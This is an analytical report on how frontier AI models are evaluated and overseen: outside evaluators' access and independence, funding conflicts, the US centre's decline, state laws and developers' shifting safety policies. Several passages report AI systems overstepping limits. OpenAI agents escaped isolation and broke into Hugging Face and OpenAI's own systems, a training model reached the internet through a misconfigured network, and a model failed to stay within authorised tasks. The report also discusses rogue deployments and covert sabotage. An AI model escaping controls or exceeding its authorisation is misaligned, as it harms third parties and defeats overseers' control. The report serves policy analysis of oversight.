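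| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Not normally | Yes, with narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Not fully disclosed | OpenAI | Not normally | In part |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably the developer | Developer | Not normally | Not specified |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Developer | Yes | Yes, at some risk to its access |
| European Commission | European taxpayers | The law | Only what member states share | Within confidentiality rules |

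### Private evaluators

METR is a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests whether models would secretly work against their developers. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a commercial security firm. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed all three alongside the American and British institutes. It had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release.

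Their access has varied a lot. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but a 2024 blog post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, found no sign that it had received special access since. By spring 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge.

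METR also seems to influence what developers disclose. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate research, and expected the company to revise the public version of its report as METR's updated review described. Getting a company to revise a report is easier than getting it to add a safeguard or delay a release.

Most outside testers work on worse terms than METR. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external testers often get limited access, limited information and little time, which makes their tests less rigorous. Some contracts also restrict what testers can say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

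### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December, Anthropic had kept most of this promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a narrower arrangement.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

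Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four qualities Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave well. Not all of the company's evaluators are free to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, still needs the company's approval.

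Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and they work for an authority that can punish it. METR has similar access but lacks that authority.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

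The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the investigations valuable and the groups running them credible, but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The second gap is more serious, because outside testers would need to check voluntary commitments if government oversight ended.

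OpenAI also controls much of what staff can tell the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo cannot publish what it learns from those interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than those of a pilot at OpenAI that summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, could not disclose the company's redactions in that pilot.

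Staff may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell assessors.

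### When the tested company pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please it. Suppose that it earns $2 million a year from the developer, and that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The harsh report then costs it an average of $600,000 in the following year:

(40% − 10%) × $2 million = $600,000.

Even without lying, an evaluator paid by the developer it is testing might soften a conclusion or choose not to run a test that would annoy the client. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

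Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, has this problem. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since they became partners in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive losing an evaluation contract, but it may care a great deal about the partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

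Refusing payment helps an evaluator stay independent, but the developer can still withhold access. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. When METR and Redwood investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

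They stood by their findings and said that OpenAI's redactions and comments had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is probably the best evidence that dependence on access can affect even an evaluator that takes no money. UK AISI faces a milder version of the same pressure, because a developer can stop sending it models but can't make its staff redundant.

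Other industries have several remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest. A regulator can forbid auditors from doing other business with their clients, or make it hard for a client to dismiss them. It can also pool fees from the whole industry and assign the auditors itself, so that auditors don't lose business for writing a harsh report.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these remedies work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system on a random group of factories. It assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and re-measured pollution at some factories to check their work. Auditors under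 the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A regulator could also punish the factories, so an honest report had consequences that a report on an AI model may not have.

Anthropic, which now pays its own evaluator, thinks that money for evaluators should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". If governments withdrew their funding, somebody would have to organise a pool of money from other sources.

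### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page safety accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

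The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves, but the accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press, so it is also unclear who would notice if a company broke its commitments. The signatories had until the end of the year to hire their auditors, so there was little to assess in early December.

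ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. If such agreements are enough to meet the accord, a company can comply by choosing its own assessors and agreeing a narrow scope with each. The assessors would still be useful, but a company could exclude anything it wanted to hide from the scope.

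The board committee may be the most promising part. Rost uses a standard account of accountability with three requirements: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. An auditor hired by the company meets only the first requirement, but a board committee could meet the other two because it can delay a release.

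OpenAI's safety committee has apparently delayed models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). Requests for more information had delayed models at other times. The campaign group is critical of OpenAI's restructuring, so it had little reason to flatter the company. No public evaluator is confirmed to have delayed a model. However, the committee's reasons are not public, and its members are directors of OpenAI. An independent auditor's report would give such a committee better grounds for acting and make problems harder to ignore.

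### Other governments

One government's testers can partly replace another's. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and shared its results with the US institute, which didn't have its own agreement with Anthropic until August, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. British taxpayers fund UK AISI, and it can draw on British intelligence, so it does better than any private evaluator on two of the four questions.

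But developers still control the institute's access to their models. If Anthropic and OpenAI did withhold new models from it in September, as reported, the best substitute for the US centre weakened only three months after the centre stopped publishing. British ministers also decide what the institute works on and have no duty to cover the risks Americans care about most.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without the developer's permission. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The EU therefore has the penalty that is missing when the deterrence model is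 applied to UK AISI or the US centre.

These powers are only a few months old and have limits. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. The Commission has no intelligence agency, so it depends on member states for classified information. The Act applies mainly to models offered in Europe, so it may do little about a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

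### State laws

American states are also building oversight, mostly around private auditors. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent verification organisations, private groups that a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One law sets up a framework for these organisations and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Illinois has also passed an audit law. A federal bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act, would also use verification organisations, and OpenAI told one of the sponsors that it supported that part.

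New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies more on disclosure. The largest developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. This information is useful to the public, but it comes from the developers themselves, so the law does less to replace an outside tester.

A compulsory audit would stop a developer from refusing all outside scrutiny, which no voluntary arrangement can do. It might not stop the developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list. Although private auditing reduces the expertise a government needs, the state would still need staff who could recognise a bad audit and withdraw the auditor's licence. The Federal Aviation Administration had legal powers over Boeing but too few specialists to check the work it had delegated, and a state office that licensed AI auditors could easily end up in the same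 position.

### How insurers changed the design of cars

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has no authority over manufacturers, but its tests have changed how they build cars. In 2012 it began crashing cars at 40 miles an hour into a barrier so that only the outer quarter of the front, on the driver's side, hit it, as in a crash with a tree or pole. The government's frontal crash test used the full width of the car. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened their designs, and good ratings became common within a few years.

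Some manufacturers had strengthened mainly the side that the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating. It then began rating the passenger side as well. If a tester never changes its tests, scores may therefore improve more than the products do. This danger is greater in AI, where a developer can train a model on a known test and the model may detect that it is being tested.

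The institute's success depended on several conditions. It buys cars from dealers, so manufacturers cannot refuse to have their cars tested. Its funding comes from insurers, who save money when crashes injure fewer people, and manufacturers cannot cut it off. It publishes ratings that buyers can easily compare, and buyers care about them because their own safety is at stake. It also works alongside a government that runs its own crash tests, publishes the results and sets legal minimum standards.

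AI testers have only some of these advantages. Anyone can pay to use a released model and try to get round its safeguards, but testers need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or one with its safeguards switched off. UK AISI needed that kind of access for much of its most useful work. Cyber-insurers would gain from safer models and could fund a similar institute, though they would have to agree to share the cost. Customers put less pressure on AI developers than car buyers put on manufacturers, because an unsafe model mostly endangers other people. The crash tests are good evidence that private testing can work without legal powers, but not that it will work if the manufacturer decides which cars to hand over.

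### Whether public testing holds back private testing

Government testing might be one reason the private market is small. A developer has less reason to pay a private firm if a government institute will test its model for free, and a government's name probably reassures customers more. Public evaluators also compete with private firms for the same few specialists. If so, private testers would gain staff and customers when government withdraws, and total testing might fall very little or even rise.

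Some of the evidence from 2026 is consistent with private evaluators taking on testing when government steps back. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August, while CNBC puts the total contributions METR received in 2024 at $13.6 million. The commitments are about seven times the US centre's annual appropriation of $10 million, although METR may spend them over several years. Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and raised $40 million. After the centre stopped publishing in June, METR published evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Anyone who had relied on the centre's reports on American models could get at least part of what they wanted from METR.

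But the centre's weakness probably didn't cause this growth. The summer's incidents would have alarmed donors, politicians and developers even if the centre had been thriving. Donors fund METR, and they weren't choosing between its tests and a free government service. Britain was also expanding its public testing at the time, so specialists had hardly been freed up to work elsewhere.

The earlier record doesn't show much crowding out either. METR seems to have lost its special access in mid-2023, months before UK AISI opened. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent evaluations since GPT-4 and has since expanded them. OpenAI began working with both governments during the same years. The US institute even tried to create business for private evaluators. In February 2025 it chose Scale AI to develop tests with it, which developers could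 then have Scale run. Developers could decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise need costly testing facilities of their own. Scale was advertising its own services, but the agreement shows that a public evaluator can bring customers to private ones.

The argument for crowding out is strongest for routine tests, such as standard sets of questions that any competent firm can run, and much weaker for tests that require secret information. Anthropic credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). A private firm can hire people who used to work in intelligence, but their knowledge goes out of date, and gaining more customers would not give the firm a right to new secrets.

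If the US centre closed, the National Security Agency and the agency behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier would still have some of this knowledge. The greater loss might be an unclassified setting where people who understand both the threats and the models can work with developers.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if developers are also hiring their own evaluators. The administration hasn't given a clear answer. One sensible role would be to check the private evaluators by repeating a sample of their tests and comparing the results, much as the experiment in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. That would take fewer people than testing every model, but the government testers would need to be at least as skilled as the evaluators they check. They would also need access that a developer could not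 withdraw when it disliked the results, and neither METR's donors nor the White House accord can provide that.

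## How developers' safety practice changed as the US centre weakened

Most of the US centre's staff faced dismissal in February 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their written safety policies between April 2025 and February 2026. The centre stopped publishing in June 2026. In the second half of that year, with the centre at its weakest, both companies delayed models and OpenAI twice paused training. If the centre strongly influenced developers, their safety practice should have slackened further in that period.

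### More developers signed up to a small centre

On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before and after release and to do joint research with it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI action plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both agreements were "ongoing". The centre's appropriation was still flat, and the White House had removed its director a month earlier, so cooperation didn't depend on a growing budget or stable leadership.

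The three companies may have been responding to the White House. Axios reports that the announcement came a day after news that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. A developer that expected compulsory vetting had a good reason to sign up for voluntary vetting. But the negotiations may have begun long before that news, so the timing is only suggestive.

Signing an agreement demands little of a developer, however, and doesn't guarantee much testing. According to NIST's announcement, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, which partly answers this objection. Developers often supplied versions with weakened or no safeguards, which an outsider cannot get without real cooperation. Specialists from other agencies took part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

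NIST's total of forty evaluations since the first agreements in August 2024 would average about two a month. But NIST doesn't give yearly figures, so the pace could have halved after February 2025 without outsiders noticing. The evaluations may also vary widely in effort, from a day of automated questions to a month of expert attacks. NIST gave the total on the day it announced the new agreements, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about testing at Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI.

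The later evidence is even more limited. A week after the announcement, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's page about the agreements had disappeared. The link first led to an error message and then to the centre's website. The agreements seem to have survived, since NIST was still describing the centre's "voluntary agreements" in November. But the centre stopped publishing assessments in June. That summer, Transformer compared two system cards from companies with older agreements, and neither card credited the centre with any findings.

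The objection is partly right. The May agreements show that a small, politically weak centre could still attract developers, but they don't show that it tested more models or tested them as well as before. By contrast, the much better-funded UK AISI reportedly lost access that September.

### OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI published the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, two months after the threatened dismissals at the centre. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how firmly the framework's clauses bind the company, distinguishing those that demand a precaution from those that only request, encourage or allow one.

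One analysis found that OpenAI's safety framework doesn't require testing for any risk. It requests tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves itself. These cover only a few of the 24 categories in MIT's catalogue of AI risks. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the safety group's advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

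The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a model with a similarly dangerous capability. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. An independent evaluator with access to both companies' models would be a much better judge, and the US centre was one of very few bodies that might have served as one.

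This is evidence that the policy is weak, but it is less clear that it became weaker in 2025. Coggins and colleagues studied only the 2025 version. They criticise it for dropping the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which they say encourages OpenAI to release medium-risk models without extra safeguards. OpenAI said it dropped those levels because it had not used them in practice. That is plausible, since it had already released o1 in 2024 with a medium rating for biological and chemical risks, while the US centre still had the administration's full support.

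OpenAI's list of priorities became narrower. The 2025 version has three areas and leaves out persuasion, for which the company had given o1 a medium rating. Competition is at least as good an explanation for this as the centre's troubles, which had begun only weeks earlier and would hardly have had time to affect a company's testing policy.

Another possible sign of slackening came in July 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. People moved in a reorganisation can see it as a closure, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's capacity fell without knowing how many people still did the work.

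### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits the argument about withdrawal better, because the company partly blamed the government. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they weren't ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that language.

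Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

- It could not always tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
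- Government action on AI safety had been slow, in what the company called "an anti-regulatory political climate".
- It might be impossible for one company to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

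Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

The company didn't mention the US centre, but a stronger centre could have helped with the first and third problems. It could have paid for better tests of biological risk or started laboratory trials earlier. It already convened a group of national security experts from across government, who might have advised on protecting models from theft. A strong public evaluator might also have filled a gap that Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that broader outside review of its risk reports isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it.

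The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An outside tester would not face those consequences, so it could have made that judgement more honestly. This is the most convincing explanation of how the centre's weakness might have contributed to the change. But the problem arises from never having built a large evaluator, and the centre was no larger in 2024, when Anthropic still had its pledge.

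The pledge had also been conditional for longer than many people realised. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards. The first version of the policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the second also allowed it if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the second version dates from 15 October 2024, less than two months after Anthropic signed its agreement with the US institute. The company therefore gave itself more room to respond to rivals while US public testing was gaining strength.

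The administration's hostility to regulation slowed the safety laws Anthropic wanted and also shaped the centre's new mandate. This political change could have weakened both the centre and Anthropic's pledge at about the same time, even if neither affected the other. The stated role of politics therefore does not show that the centre's weakening affected the pledge. A larger budget for the centre would not have removed the political cause.

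Anthropic's behaviour has changed less than the loss of the pledge suggests. Williams and Freund note that the company kept all its existing safeguards, including the stricter ones against chemical and biological weapons that it had activated in May 2025, three months after the threatened dismissals at the centre. It did weaken its promise about future models. It used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals didn't match it, but now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

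Some critics preferred the new wording because it was more honest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic was giving up firm barriers to release, but that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They worry more that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

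Anthropic published four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be reasonable when models change this quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to a particular promise.

### Disclosure

The best evidence of a decline in safety practice soon after February 2025 concerns disclosure. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a model card, its equivalent of a system card. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas earlier testers had months.

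These lapses came so soon that they are hard to connect to any loss of testing capacity at the centre, although they are what we would expect if the centre had influenced developers. They fit a change in the government's attitude better than a shortage of staff at the centre. Developers could have concluded from Vice President Vance's speech in Paris that the new administration cared less about safety documents, and they were also competing to release models quickly.

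Independent scorecards show conflicting trends after the centre weakened. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the grades of the three leading American developers rose between December 2024 and July 2025: Anthropic's from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C, and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C−. But in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two indexes measure different things, and the questions in both changed between editions, so neither reliably shows the trend. Neither was designed to isolate the effect of public testing.

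Anthropic has disclosed more in at least one respect since February 2026. The new version of its policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, this report must explain how dangerous capabilities and safeguards fit together, assess the overall risk, and give the company's reasons for going ahead. It also covers some models used only internally. But the company still decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

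New legal requirements could well explain this improvement instead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and produce quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports contain much the same information as those quarterly reports. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the law.

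In February 2026, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy, along with references to cyber operations. Its compliance framework covers all of them. A state law therefore kept Anthropic formally committed to assessing dangers that its voluntary policy no longer covered, at a time when the federal centre could not require it to do so.

OpenAI also began publishing more. It released figures showing how its models had improved in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and hoped they would help the industry agree on a common measure of progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they are hard to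 compare between companies. A public evaluator that ran the same measurement on every company's models would solve much of this problem.

### Training pauses and delayed models

Developers became most visibly cautious in the second half of 2026, after the US centre had stopped publishing. The behaviour of OpenAI's models was the main cause of this caution.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cyber test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's research systems.

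OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives that incident as one of two reasons for greater caution. The other was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with little human direction.

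Another escape followed on 20 September, when a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It now aims to train frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of models with tools.

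These changes are more convincing than a new policy document because OpenAI gave up computing power and training time to make them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI says that it also lost ground to competitors because of its pause, and that it didn't know whether they were applying comparable standards. The company has an interest in looking responsible, but few firms would stop training their best models for 11 days just to improve their image.

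OpenAI has also proposed a stricter standard for itself and others in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries is difficult.

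None of the causes OpenAI gives is a finding by a public evaluator. A better-funded US centre probably wouldn't have prevented the July incident, because its agreements cover model testing and joint research, and the failure was in OpenAI's internal network. The centre might have warned OpenAI sooner about what its models could do, but OpenAI was running the test because it already suspected they were dangerous.

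OpenAI may not have been careful before it added the new safeguards. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he is right, some of the improvement after July only repaired failures that had built up while outsiders weren't looking. No court has tested the claim yet, and proving it would not show that a stronger federal evaluator would have noticed the failures.

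Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models, the first stage of building them, by six weeks. The company says the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so the delay went beyond what its own policy required. This suggests that written commitments, whether they are getting stronger or weaker, are a poor guide to what a developer will do.

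Companies can also be sued for slowing down together. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The White House accord allows companies to meet and set safety standards, which may reduce the legal risk. If so, the government made restraint easier without relying on the centre.

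### Rival explanations for each change

The table lists the main changes that have a reasonably clear date.

| Date | Change | Direction | Stated cause | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework | Somewhat weaker | It hadn't used the risk levels it dropped | Competition, or the political turn against regulation |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Stronger | Its own policy required them | Fear of blame for a disaster |
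| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework | Stronger | California's SB 53 and other rules | Demand from customers |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause and adds Risk Reports | Weaker promise, more disclosure | Unclear thresholds, politics and the difficulty of acting alone | Competition |
| May 2026 | Three more developers sign agreements with the US centre | Wider access | Better assessment of AI capabilities and security | Fear of compulsory vetting |
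| July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly disbands its preparedness team | Disputed | OpenAI says the team remains | Reorganisation |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training and expands monitoring | Stronger | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber capability | Political and public pressure |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | Stronger | A model's escape on 20 September | Political and public pressure |
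| September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Stronger | More time needed to meet safety standards | Fear of lawsuits or new restrictions |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pre-training by six weeks | Stronger | Work on safety and security | The summer's incidents, despite the company's denial |

Most of the entries show stronger practice, but counting them would be misleading because a promise about every future model could matter more than several short pauses. Companies also announce new safeguards but rarely disclose that they have tested a model less thoroughly, so the public record probably makes practice look better than it is.

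None of the reasons companies gave for these changes was the strength or weakness of the US centre. This is evidence against the centre's weakening having had a large effect, but companies choose which reasons to give, and one that had relaxed because fewer officials were testing its models would be unlikely to say so. Anthropic benefits from blaming the government for a weak policy, and OpenAI benefits from presenting its pauses as responsible choices.

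The order of events does not fit well with the argument that withdrawing funding weakens safety practice. Developers weakened their policies mainly before March 2026, while the centre was still publishing, and showed more restraint after June, when it had stopped. These dates do not show that weakening the centre made developers safer either, because the models' capabilities and the incidents they caused were changing at the same time.

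Suppose it were possible to score safety practice out of 100, and that the score rose from 50 to 65 during 2026. The summer's incidents might have added 15 points while the centre's weakness made no difference. Or the incidents might have added 25 points while the centre's weakness took away 10. Both explanations give the same total:

50 + 15 + 0 = 65

50 + 25 − 10 = 65

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need a comparison group of similar developers that had the same incidents but a strong evaluator, and no such group exists. The leading American developers all dealt with the same US centre, and the incidents alarmed all of them. UK AISI also tested many of their models until at least the summer, so its work may have hidden some of the harm from the centre's decline. With only about five companies, one chief executive's change of mind can look like a trend.

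Developers kept cooperating with the US centre when it weakened, and they did not abandon restraint, which makes the most pessimistic prediction unlikely. But the centre kept testing models throughout, so this is little evidence of what would happen if an evaluator closed. The weakening could still have caused a modest loss, such as a few faults a year that the centre would have found with more staff and that nobody else reported.

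The centre could reduce this uncertainty without revealing anything sensitive by publishing how many models it tests each year, how many days it has with each before release, and how many faults developers fix as a result. Outsiders could then at least see whether its work had declined along with its standing. NIST already counts evaluations and has reported a total of more than 40.
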